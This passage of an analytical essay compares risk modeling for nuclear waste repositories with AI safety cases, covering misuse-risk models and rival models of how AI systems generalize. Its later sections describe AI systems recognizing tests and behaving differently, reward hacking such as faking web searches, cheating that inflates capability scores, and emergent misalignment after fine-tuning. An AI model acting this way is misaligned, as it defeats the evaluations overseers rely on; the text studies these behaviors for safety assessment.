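No similar record exists for the chance of disaster given a flaw, which Ord and colleagues call the hardest part of the formula to estimate. Instead, they work out how small it would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. If society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths from a collider that might kill 6.5 billion people, the chance of a flaw multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the chance of a flaw is only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 percent, and they see no argument that would justify such a low figure.

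The same method can be used on WIPP, whose limits are much less strict. On the mean curve of the verification test, the chance of exceeding the release limit was below 1 in 1,000. The table shows the highest chance of a large release, given a flaw, at which WIPP would still pass if EPA's limits applied to the full probability, including the remainder. These values ignore the small calculated part of the probability.

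| Chance that the argument is flawed | For the 1-in-10 limit | For the 1-in-1,000 limit at ten times the release |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Any value | Any value |
| 1% | Any value | 10% |
| 20% | 50% | 0.5% |

The 1-in-10 limit is thus fairly easy to defend against unknown errors. The stricter limit is hard to defend if flaws are as common as Bredehoeft's figure suggests, because someone would have to argue that a flawed assessment still has less than a 0.5 percent chance of missing a release that large.

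Physical limits can sometimes provide that argument. Yucca Mountain's fuel contained only about six times as much carbon-14 as the old release limit allowed, so no error in the model could raise the carbon-14 release above six times the limit. Such a bound hardly helps at WIPP. EPA sets each isotope's limit per million curies of waste, so a limit of 100 curies permits a release of 344 curies from the plant's 3.44 million, and the whole inventory is 10,000 times that amount.

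In *Comprehensiveness of scenarios in the safety assessment of nuclear waste repositories*, Tosoni, Salo and colleagues also use bounds to deal with doubt about whether a list of scenarios is complete. They include the residual uncertainty explicitly and calculate a range for a probability that involves the safety threshold. If the whole range is above or below the acceptable limit, the analyst can reach a conclusion despite the incomplete list.

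Analysts can therefore bound the remainder as a whole, but they can't estimate it in a way that experts would have to accept. They can give a defensible range for how often arguments like theirs fail. To assess the consequences of a failure, they have to rely on physical limits and independent barriers, and otherwise on judgment.

### The case for refusing to assign probabilities

Some people would not give models precise probabilities. Zanetti (2023), in *Confidence in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, argues against using them to represent scientists' degrees of belief that a model is correct, and proposes that scientists instead state how confident they are in a set of probabilities for the quantity of interest. For example, a panel might have medium confidence that the yearly chance of an intrusion is between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, and high confidence only in a wider range. The European regulators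 mentioned earlier similarly wrote that nobody can quantify conceptual uncertainties that come from poor understanding. Rojas and colleagues explain that even in GLUE, a likelihood expresses belief in a model's predictions and is not formally the probability that the model correctly represents the system.

The weights for Yucca Flat support this caution. The same model received 8 percent under one criterion and 66 percent under another, so the weights do not measure the probability that the model is right, and reporting them to two significant figures adds little information.

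But a regulator who refuses to use weights still has to approve or reject the site. In the plutonium example, approving it under a limit on the mean dose amounts to treating the pessimistic model as less than 9 percent likely. Someone who rejects precise probabilities can accept this and still object to a calculation that assigns the model a weight of 2 percent rather than 4. The disagreement is then about how wide the range of weights allowed by the evidence is, and it affects the decision only if that range includes 9 percent.

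## How could an AI safety case represent rival models of misuse?

A safety case for an AI system could treat different accounts of how an attack unfolds as rival models, calculate the risk under each, and show the results side by side. The leading published models of AI misuse don't do this yet. They assume one form of attack and put probability distributions on its parameters, much as the repository analysts sampled parameters within one set of linked models. The calculated risk can depend more on the assumed form of attack than on the parameter values.

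### From an attack scenario to an annual loss

The fullest published method comes from Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. Analysts choose scenarios, break each one into steps, and estimate the risk without AI. They then ask experts how AI would change each estimate, and combine the answers by Monte Carlo sampling. The yearly risk of a scenario is

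risk = *N* × *a* × *P* × *D*

where *N* is the number of attackers, *a* the attempts each makes in a year, *P* the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *D* the damage from a success.

A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to computer crime. Each scenario is defined by its attacker, target and type of attack. In one, a criminal group breaks into a small company through a flaw in an internet-facing program and demands a ransom. Murray and colleagues divide attacks into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog that sorts attackers' actions into 14 "tactics", such as gaining access or stealing data. An attack succeeds only if every step in the model succeeds.

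The experts use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, to estimate uplift, the increase in an attacker's chance of success that AI provides. For each task, they assume it is the hardest one the AI can do and estimate how likely each step of the attack would be to succeed. Nine security experts did this for one scenario. For the other eight scenarios, AI systems prompted to play experts made the estimates, and a human expert checked for implausible values.

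In the models, AI raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The analysts had included only scenarios where they expected AI to help noticeably, so this share is not representative of computer crime. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

### What is sampled and what is fixed?

For each factor, an expert gives a best guess and the lowest and highest plausible values, and says how confident they are in that range. Analysts fit a bell-like curve with fixed ends to these answers. In each run, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves, and calculates the risk. Using one expert per run keeps a pessimist's answers together, so the results reflect disagreement between experts.

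This method uses a single loop over uncertain inputs. The WIPP analysts also ran an inner loop over chance events, which Murray and colleagues list as a possible extension of their method but leave out for simplicity. Each draw therefore produces an average yearly loss. Like the expected dose at Yucca Mountain, this average can be the same for frequent small losses as for a rare enormous one.

The structure is the same in every draw. It includes the choice of scenarios, the list of steps, the rules for combining them, the benchmark assigned to each factor, and the attackers' access to the AI. According to the methodology paper, the experts' ranges express their uncertainty "within the bounds of the model", a condition that also applied to the WIPP distributions.

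One fixed value matters particularly for missing models. When several routes lead to the same goal, analysts can add a "leak", the chance that an attacker succeeds by a route nobody has modeled. With a leak of *p*₀ and modeled routes with chances *p*₁ to *p*ₘ, the overall chance is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₀)(1 − *p*₁) … (1 − *p*ₘ)

Murray and colleagues set the leak, the chance of harm through routes outside the model, to zero for simplicity, though they acknowledge that they have not covered every route. A leak of 1 percent would hardly matter beside a modeled route with a 30 percent chance. If defenses cut the chance of harm through that route to 0.01 percent, the leak would account for nearly all the remaining risk.

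The method's checks mostly concern the numbers. In one test, the analysts secretly falsified three of twelve probabilities before sending them to a reviewer, who objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a reviewer would notice a missing step or a wrong rule for combining steps.

### Ten steps, three structures

Suppose an attack has ten steps, and an attacker without AI has a 70 percent chance of completing each one. If one failure ends the attack, the overall chance of success is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8 percent. If AI help raises the chance at each step to 80 percent, the overall chance rises to 10.7 percent.

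If the attacker gets three independent tries at each step, the chance of passing a step is 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3 percent, without help and 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 percent, with it. In a third structure, one underlying skill determines success at every step, so an attacker who can do one step can do all ten.

| Structure | Success without help | Success with help | Relative rise | Absolute rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
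| One try, steps independent | 2.8% | 10.7% | 3.8-fold | 7.9 points |
| Three tries, all independent | 76.1% | 92.3% | 1.2-fold | 16.2 points |
| One skill decides every step | 70% | 80% | 1.1-fold | 10 points |

The chances of success on a single try at a step are the same in every row. A developer that allows at most a doubling of an attacker's chances would reject the system under the first structure and accept it under the second. If the limit were a rise of 10 percentage points, the two verdicts would switch. Which structure is more pessimistic therefore depends on how the limit is written, so the developer can't simply choose the more pessimistic one.

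Sampling the probabilities does not bring the one-try structure's result near 76 percent. Suppose the experts put each step's chance of success without help between 60 and 80 percent. If the computer draws the ten values independently, most results fall between about 1.8 and 4.3 percent. If all ten values rise and fall together, the results range from 0.6 to 10.7 percent.

### Which structural choices matter?

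The mix of attackers matters as well as their average ability. Suppose half have a 50 percent chance at each of ten steps and half have a 90 percent chance. The average chance at the first step is 70 percent, and multiplying that figure across all ten steps gives an overall success rate of 2.8 percent. The actual rate is 17.5 percent, nearly all of it from the skilled half. Multiplying the steps is still correct if each estimate is conditional on the attacker having passed the earlier ones, as intended in the methodology paper. That conditional chance is already 76 percent by the second step, an increase that an expert who keeps picturing an average attacker will miss.

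AI's effect on the risk also depends on whether one step limits success. Nine steps with a 99 percent chance of success and one with a 3.1 percent chance also give 2.8 percent overall. AI that made the nine easy steps certain would raise this only to 3.1 percent, while AI that added 10 percentage points to the hard step would raise it to 12 percent. Scores on a benchmark that tests mainly the easy steps could therefore rise greatly with almost no change in the risk.

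Murray and colleagues expect more people to attempt attacks when attacks succeed more often, but they do not model this effect. If the AI's help in the one-try structure also doubled the number of attackers, successful attacks would rise 7.6-fold instead of 3.8-fold.

### Attackers adapt, but rock does not

An attacker who fails can study the defense and try something else. Water can't do this when engineers install a better barrier. People also cause the releases in the WIPP assessment, but they are drilling crews who hit the waste by accident while looking for oil or gas.

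Suppose attackers can use a route that works 10 percent of the time or another that works 6 percent of the time, and all of them use the better one. A new defense then cuts that route's success rate to 2 percent. A model that assumes attackers keep using the same route predicts that their success rate will fall from 10 to 2 percent. If they switch to the other route, it falls only to 6 percent. Defenders may then respond, so an accurate model of this year's attacks can be wrong next year.

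Different attackers can also fit different models at the same time, whereas water at a particular site moves the same way whichever model analysts prefer. This makes the probabilities given to rival models of misuse ambiguous. A 10 percent weight on the three-try structure could mean that a tenth of attackers are that persistent, or that there is a 10 percent chance that all of them are. Both readings give an average success rate of about 10 percent without AI. But with 100 attackers, the first gives about 10 successes, while the second gives a 90 percent chance of about 3 and a 10 percent chance of about 76. Analysts should state in the safety case which reading they intend, because the second includes a much worse outcome.

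### What a laboratory trial can and cannot supply

Experiments can replace some of the experts' guesses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work alone on five tasks. Together, the tasks resemble part of the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned about half the people to use leading AI systems as well as the internet, and the rest to use only the internet. The AI systems ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

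The main outcome was completing three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of these success rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible both with AI greatly reducing the success rate and with AI more than doubling it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

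The AI group did better on some other measures. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

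The trial also gives some evidence about model structure. Participants could retry each task as often as they liked, yet only 9 of the 153 completed the core sequence. This fits a model with a limiting step better than one in which persistence overcomes every obstacle. Most participants grew cells, but few completed the later core tasks. The AI systems often gave wrong answers in the DNA-assembly task, so their help was weak where participants needed it most. However, the trial lasted only eight weeks, and more persistent people might eventually have succeeded.

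An analyst also cannot multiply the pooled figure along a chain of tasks. The same statistical model estimates a 1.3-fold rise for the core sequence, whereas multiplying 1.4 across three tasks would give a rise of almost threefold. The two estimates do not measure quite the same thing, since 1.4 is a prediction for a new task of the same kind, but the gap still shows how large the error could be if a safety case treated the tasks as independent and equally helped.

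In a survey accompanying the trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core sequence. Both figures were too high, and so was the predicted benefit of AI. This is only one trial, but it is a reason to widen the ranges that experts give for similar steps.

To apply the trial to a current AI system, a safety case needs further assumptions:

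| What the trial tested | What a safety case must assume |
|---|---|
| AI systems available in mid-2025 | How much more newer systems help |
| Novices with four hours of training in using AI | How skilled and persistent real attackers are |
| Separate tasks in an equipped laboratory | How hard it is to obtain materials and combine the tasks |
| Eight weeks of work | How success grows with more time |
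| General-purpose AI systems | How much specialized biology tools add |

Analysts could sample the trial's ratio from its interval, but most assumptions in the right-hand column concern the structure of the attack or the population of attackers. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers work done at a computer. Ten people without a science background completed written and multiple-choice tasks, and 47 with a science background and programming experience attempted coding tasks. Such a study can inform the planning steps of a misuse model, but not the steps that require laboratory skill. As of early October 2026, no laboratory trial with 2026 systems appears to have been published.

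### Why publishing an AI system changes the model

A developer can keep an AI system on its own computers and let people use it through accounts. It can also publish the system's weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. These weights are unrelated to the weights used to combine rival models.

The developer of a hosted system can monitor requests, ban accounts and withdraw the system, so an attacker has to avoid detection as well as complete the technical steps. Suppose each step in the one-try structure carries a 10 percent chance of a ban that ends the attack. The chance of success with AI help falls from 10.7 percent to 0.8¹⁰ × 0.9¹⁰, or 3.7 percent. This estimate is optimistic, because a banned attacker might open another account or carry on without AI. Retrying is also less useful on a hosted system, since each new request gives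 the developer another chance to detect the attack.

Publishing the system removes the developer's monitoring and bans from this chain. An analyst could represent that by setting the chance of a ban to zero, as the NRC staff set *K*d to zero to represent freely moving plutonium. But publishing also lets others retrain the system or connect it to new tools, so an attacker may eventually have a more capable system than the one the developer tested.

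It also makes recall impossible. If the system adds a 2 percent chance of a successful attack each year, withdrawing it after one year would limit the total to 2 percent, while ten years of availability would raise it to about 18 percent. The yearly chance might fall as defenses improve or attackers move to newer systems.

In the cyber paper, Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, either because they have bypassed the safeguards or because they use a modified open-weight system. Their estimates therefore fit open-weight systems better than hosted ones, and are probably too high for a hosted system whose safeguards work. They do not compare the two kinds of release, so the differences described here are inferences.

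Monitoring also provides evidence. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes how developers can compare records of usage and incidents after release with their earlier risk analysis. A developer that publishes an AI system's weights cannot see most of what people do with their own copies, so it loses both a barrier against misuse and a way to discover that it chose the wrong model of misuse.

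### What the 2026 papers propose

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop with 22 experts, observes that a model's structure is hard to revisit once analysts have chosen it. Researchers have not agreed on which kind of structure suits which risk.

They call the usual assumption that parameters are independent "rarely justified", because an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at others. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) likewise finds that published estimates tend to neglect such dependencies. Modeling every dependency is hard because *n* parameters have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Five parameters have 10 pairs and ten have 45, and experts would have little evidence about most of them.

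Jackson and colleagues favor running several models with different structures. They suggest averaging the results, perhaps with Bayesian model averaging, as in climate science and epidemiology. But the catastrophes these models describe have not happened, so there are few outcomes to use in updating the experts' prior weights on each model.

Their other suggestion needs less evidence. Models that disagree about the size of a risk may still agree on which defense would reduce it most, and that can be enough to choose one. As in the groundwater comparisons, though, agreement is weak evidence if the models share benchmarks and assumptions.

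The workshop participants also thought that many current models may give only lower bounds on risk, because they cover a small part of the possible risks. A model's total is a lower bound only if its estimates for the covered scenarios are not too high. Assuming that every attacker has full access could make those estimates too high, so the total can overstate the risk from a well-guarded hosted system even if it leaves out many scenarios.

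Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single score can give a false sense of precision. A risk may consist of several interacting scenarios, none of them dominant, and they do not settle how to express that clearly. Touzet and colleagues want risk models to supply evidence to safety cases rather than compete with them. Under that approach, a safety case could also include a written argument about the structures that no one could quantify.

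### What a safety case could borrow from repositories

The following suggestions are inferences from repository practice, not proposals from the AI papers.

Developers could sample a switch between model structures along with the other inputs, as the WIPP analysts did for microbial gas. The switch might set whether the model allows one try or several at each step. Developers should also plot each structure's results separately, as Sandia did for its two water models.

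Where the results fall on both sides of a limit, reviewers could use a break-even weight, as for plutonium at Yucca Mountain. In the ten-step example, the one-try structure gives a rise of 7.9 points and the three-try structure 16.2. With a limit of 10 points, the weighted average reaches the limit when

7.9 (1 − *w*) + 16.2 *w* = 10

so *w*, the weight on the persistent attacker, is about 25 percent. Reviewers would also need to settle whether that weight is a share of attackers or a degree of doubt.

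Experts could estimate the chance of the whole attack separately from the chances of its steps. According to the methodology paper, a broad estimate can include routes that a detailed model leaves out. If experts put the whole attack at 15 percent but their estimates for the steps multiply to 2.8 percent, either their estimates are inconsistent or the model is missing retries or routes. Analysts could also replace the zero leak with a range and report how large the leak would have to be to change the decision.

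The safety case should record which model structures its authors rejected and why, as EPA required for WIPP. Jackson and colleagues recommend tracking the evidence for each assumption and updating the misuse model when that evidence changes. If the system is hosted, the developer can respond to an update by tightening safeguards or withdrawing the system. A developer that plans to publish the system has to test the decision to publish against the rival structures beforehand, because it cannot recall the copies afterward.

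## How could an AI safety case represent rival models of how an AI system generalizes?

A developer tests an AI system before release, but the safety case has to support a claim about how the system behaves in use. That claim depends on how the system generalizes, meaning how it behaves in situations unlike those in which it was trained or tested. A developer could write down several rival models of generalization, state what each predicts, and calculate a failure rate under each. Research from 2025 and 2026 gives some support to at least four such models.

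### The step from tests to use

Safety cases for aircraft or reactors rely heavily on specifications, because engineers decide what each part should do before they build it. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that AI developers discover much of what a system can do after training it. They therefore have to rely more on tests.

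Testing estimates an AI system's failure rate in tests, *p*, but the safety case is about its failure rate in use, *q*. Test results alone cannot show that *p* and *q* are equal. Hydrologists had a similar problem at Yucca Flat, where they fitted models to water levels but needed to predict the movement of radioactive material.

The simplest model is that use resembles the tests, so *q* is close to *p*. A second is that the system behaves differently when it recognizes a test. A third is that it pursues whatever its training rewarded, which may not be quite what its developers wanted. A fourth is that training on one narrow task changes its behavior in unrelated areas.

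### Use resembles the tests

The best evidence for this model comes from forecasts that OpenAI made about its own systems. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations that ChatGPT users had with an earlier system and cut each off after a user's message. A newer system then wrote the next reply. Automated graders counted misbehavior in these replies and later in real conversations with the newer system. In 60 comparisons across three releases, the predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rates.

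The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehavior are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, a naive forecast that every rate would stay the same as in the previous release did about as well overall as the replayed conversations. But the replayed conversations gave better forecasts for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehavior whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

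The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the replay software and the live product. They estimate that the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5 without those differences.

These results show that real use resembles earlier real use, but they don't show that it resembles tests in general. Conventional tests look very different from real conversations. When Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labeled 98.9 to 100 percent of conventional test transcripts as tests, compared with 5.38 percent of transcripts from real use.

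The forecasts also excluded business customers and software developers who reach the system through its programming interface. They provide little information about rare failures, because a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a replay of 1 million.

### The system behaves differently when it recognizes a test

There is good evidence that AI systems can often distinguish tests from deployment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six systems with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a system's internal activity as input. In all six, the probe separated test prompts from deployment prompts better than chance.

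A system can also become better at recognizing tests during training. In September 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research reported in *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti-scheming training* that recognition of tests rose from 2 to 20.6 percent in one experimental training run. Test results could therefore improve after training partly because the system had become better at spotting them.

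Developers usually look for recognition in the reasoning that a system writes before it answers. This can be misleading. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite results from the UK AI Security Institute for two versions of Anthropic's Claude:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a test when asked afterward | 12.5% | 45.5% |
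| Mentioned being tested without a prompt | 11.0% | 2.3% |

Someone who read only the reasoning would conclude that recognition fell by about four-fifths, but by the other measure it nearly quadrupled. Even the first row is imperfect, because a system may recognize a test only when someone asks about it.

Reading the system's internal activity might avoid this problem, but the methods are not yet reliable. Donnelly and colleagues trained a system to print a special symbol in its answer whenever it recognized a test, and not to mention testing in its reasoning. The symbol showed them which prompts the system had recognized as tests. They tried three families of methods for reading internal activity, and none could reliably predict when the symbol would appear. They consider this task easier than detecting recognition in an ordinary system.

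It is less clear how much recognizing a test changes behavior. *SayDo* (2026) tested systems that control robots. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 24 percent of episodes were unsafe when its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, compared with 39 percent of its other episodes. Two other systems showed a difference in the same direction. If suspicion caused the difference, the unsafe rate would be 24 percent in a test that always aroused suspicion, even though the rate in use was 39 percent. But suspicion may be more common in tasks where the safe choice is obvious. In one episode, the system described the environment in its reasoning as a simulated evaluation and noted that refusing might be correct, but went ahead anyway.

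Results from other experiments are also mixed. According to Donnelly and colleagues, the OpenAI and Apollo researchers found that adding or removing reasoning about tests changed how often a system acted covertly, while a 2026 study of open-weight systems found small effects at most. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open systems, warns that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure. The evidence justifies including this rival model in a safety case, but not using a single correction factor to convert every test result into a failure rate in use.

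### The system pursues whatever training rewarded

Reward hacking occurs when a system learns during training to satisfy the grader that scores its output without doing what the developer intended. Williams and colleagues describe an example in GPT-5.1, which used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Its training had presumably rewarded using the browser. This behavior also had the worst forecast for GPT-5.4, with 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations predicted and 35.2 observed.

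If this model is right, failures will be most common where the training graders could not check the work. A test that uses similar graders will miss the same failures, so more tests of that kind will not help much. Unlike test recognition, this model predicts that the system, which only pursues reward, will cheat in tests too if it can get away with it.

When an AI system cheats in tests, the results are hard to interpret. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a system's "time horizon", which is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending only on how METR scored cheating.

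The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, so the choice of scoring rule matters more than the statistical interval METR stated. That interval is valid only if the scoring rule is right, just as the spread of the WIPP curves was valid only if the linked models were right. METR did not consider the figures robust.

The best scoring rule depends on the claim in the safety case. If the claim is that the system lacks a dangerous ability, counting cheating as failure could be too optimistic, since the system might have been able to do the task honestly. Cheating does count as a failure when the claim is that the system does what its users intend.

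### Narrow training changes behavior broadly

Developers and their customers often fine-tune a finished system, meaning they train it further on specialized material. In some experiments, fine-tuning on a narrow task made a system behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent.

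How a system generalizes from training material seems to depend on the material's apparent purpose. In an earlier experiment, researchers fine-tuned a system on code with security flaws, and its behavior became broadly misaligned. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the effect to a pattern of internal activity that exists before fine-tuning. Blocking this pattern during fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero, and adding it to a system that had not been fine-tuned produced misalignment in up to 45.4 percent of cases.

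These interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation, but researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the damage varied between questions, and that the system's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted where it would appear. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that scores can change substantially when different graders judge the same answers.

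Most of these experiments used deliberately harmful material, so they do not show how often ordinary updates cause similar damage. But they are enough to show that testing a system only on the subject of an update is inadequate. A bank that fine-tunes a system on financial advice, for example, should also repeat the tests on medical questions and computer code.

### What do 3,000 tests without a failure show?

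Suppose a developer runs 3,000 independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate in tests is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%

The developer can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate in tests is below about 0.1 percent. If real use resembles the tests, the same bound applies there.

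Now suppose the developer gives a 10 percent weight to a rival model in which the system recognizes every test and behaves well in all of them, but fails 5 percent of the time in use. The estimate for use becomes

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%

This is nearly six times the original bound. With 30,000 clean tests, the bound under the first model falls to 0.01 percent, but the overall estimate falls only to 0.51 percent. More such tests cannot bring the overall estimate below 0.5 percent while the weight stays at 10 percent. As in the two-model repository example, more runs only make the answer more precise under one of the models.

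A perfect record can even make the rival model more plausible. Suppose that before testing, the developer assigns the rival model a probability of 10 percent and splits the rest evenly between a negligible failure rate and a failure rate of 0.1 percent. A system with a 0.1 percent failure rate has only a 5 percent chance of passing all 3,000 tests, whereas a perfect record is certain under the rival model. By Bayes' rule, the rival model's probability rises to about 17 percent.

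Observing actual use is much more informative. If the system failed 5 percent of the time in use, the chance of seeing no failures in 100 randomly chosen conversations would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. Seeing none would therefore nearly rule out the rival model.

| Evidence | Weight on the rival model | Estimated failure rate in use |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 clean tests | 10% | 0.59% |
| 30,000 clean tests | 10% | 0.51% |
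| 3,000 clean tests and 100 clean conversations | 0.07% | 0.10% |

The last row assumes that reviewers would notice every failure and that failures are spread evenly over ordinary use. If the system fails only in rare circumstances, 100 conversations will probably miss them. The developer also cannot observe real use before release. Replayed conversations are the nearest substitute. On three measures, Williams and colleagues found that the rate of test awareness in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use.

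### How safety cases record doubt about an argument

Safety engineers already use confidence assessments to judge how sure they are of each part of the argument linking evidence to a claim. For the 3,000 tests, the developer might have 95 percent confidence in the statistical bound and 90 percent confidence that use resembles the tests. Multiplying them gives about 86 percent confidence that the failure rate in use is below 0.1 percent. This figure doesn't show how high the rate could be if the claim is wrong. Rates of 0.2 percent and 5 percent would both make it false but have very different consequences.

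Engineers also record defeaters, which are reasons a claim might fail. "The system may recognize the tests" is a defeater for the claim that test results apply when the system is in use. The developer can answer it with evidence, weaken the claim, or accept it as a remaining doubt. Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby published in 2021, divides this work into three views of the argument. In the positive view, engineers check whether the evidence and reasoning support the claim. In the negative view, they look for defeaters, and in the third, they assess the doubts that remain.

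In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed an addition to this method in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They worry that people under time pressure, or with AI tools, can produce a convincing safety case that nobody properly understands. Under their proposal, the decision-maker would write down what they understand about the system, the safety argument and the decision. They would also keep a "residual-incomprehension register", which records what they do not understand and whether the decision depends on it.

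Their proposal includes questions that could expose a missing rival model. One is whether alternative explanations were taken seriously, and another is whether the argument holds together only because the system's boundary was drawn too narrowly. The proposal also covers "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that are untrue but close enough for the purpose. The assumption that use resembles the tests could be close enough for a writing assistant but not for a system that controls machinery.

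Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company and on a published argument that advanced AI would kill everyone. They found it useful, but they were evaluating their own proposal and had not yet tried its tests of understanding on real decision makers.

All these methods can record the possibility that a system behaves differently in use than in testing, but none requires the developer to calculate the consequences. A safety case could list test recognition as a remaining doubt and still report only the 0.1 percent bound.

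### Evidence from before the tests

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticizes safety cases for the most capable AI systems more broadly, arguing that they concentrate too much on whether a developer can find problems at release. Aircraft engineers make safety decisions throughout design and production, and a successful test flight is only part of their argument that an aircraft is safe. The three researchers, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, want AI developers to identify hazards from the start, record how they reduced each one, and state who accepts the remaining risk.

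This criticism is relevant to generalization because several rival models can fit the same clean test record. Training records could help distinguish between these models by showing which behavior the graders rewarded, whether the system learned from material that resembled the tests, and what fine-tuning it received afterward.

Feakins and colleagues mention the OpenAI and Apollo work as an implicit argument for reduced risk, because the training method cut scheming from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. But the lower rate was measured in tests. If much of the improvement came from models recognizing the tests, that rate does not describe the remaining risk in use.

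OpenAI's September 2026 statement extends safety cases to training, a stage before release. A safety case written before training would depend even more on a model of generalization, because the developer would have to infer the finished system's behavior from earlier systems and smaller training runs.

### A register of rival models

A developer could also keep a register of rival models of generalization, with the calculated risk for each model and its predictions, written down before the developer looks at the results. None of the AI papers proposes a register in this form, but it would build on repository practice. EPA made DOE describe the alternative models it had seriously considered for WIPP, and European regulators recommended a register of significant uncertainties. An AI register would combine these ideas and add the advance predictions.

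The table shows what a register might contain after 3,000 clean tests. The failure rates are invented, apart from the 0.1 percent bound.

| Rival model | Predicted observation | Failure rate in use |
|---|---|---|
| Use resembles the tests | Replayed and real conversations have similar failure rates | Below 0.1% |
| The system behaves differently when it recognizes a test | Failures increase as testers remove signs of a test | 5% |
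| The system pursues whatever training rewarded | Failures are concentrated where training graders could not check | 1% |
| Narrow training changes behavior broadly | Fine-tuning changes failure rates on unrelated subjects | Below 0.1% until the next fine-tuning, then unknown until retesting |

The predictions help a developer decide what to test next. Another 27,000 tests of the same kind would do little to distinguish between the first two rows, whereas repeating a few hundred tests with fewer signs that the system is being tested might. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that disagreement between misuse models can reveal which assumptions matter most.

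Reviewers could also use a break-even weight. If the acceptable failure rate were 1 percent, and only the first two rows were in question, the limit would be reached when

0.1 (1 − *w*) + 5 *w* = 1

so *w*, the weight on test recognition, is about 18 percent.

The four rows can overlap, since a system could recognize some tests, cheat in others, and change after fine-tuning. Weights that add up to 1 would therefore be misleading unless the developer first defined combinations that don't overlap. It may be simpler to report the separate failure rates and use weights only for a few well-defined comparisons.

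### Few validated theories and frequent releases

The most serious objection is that the register would make weak theories look precise. Hydrologists disagree about how water moves through a particular rock, but they have well-tested equations for flow through pores and cracks. AI researchers have no comparable theory that predicts a system's failure rate from its training, so the 5 percent in the example could just as well be 0.5 or 50 percent. Ziosi and colleagues describe a lack of stable scientific consensus about frontier AI in general.

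Developers can partly answer this objection for common failures by comparing predictions with what happens after release, as Williams and colleagues did, but not for a catastrophe that has never happened. For such risks, a register could still list the rival models and what would count as evidence for each, but it should give a wide range for the failure rate or leave it blank.

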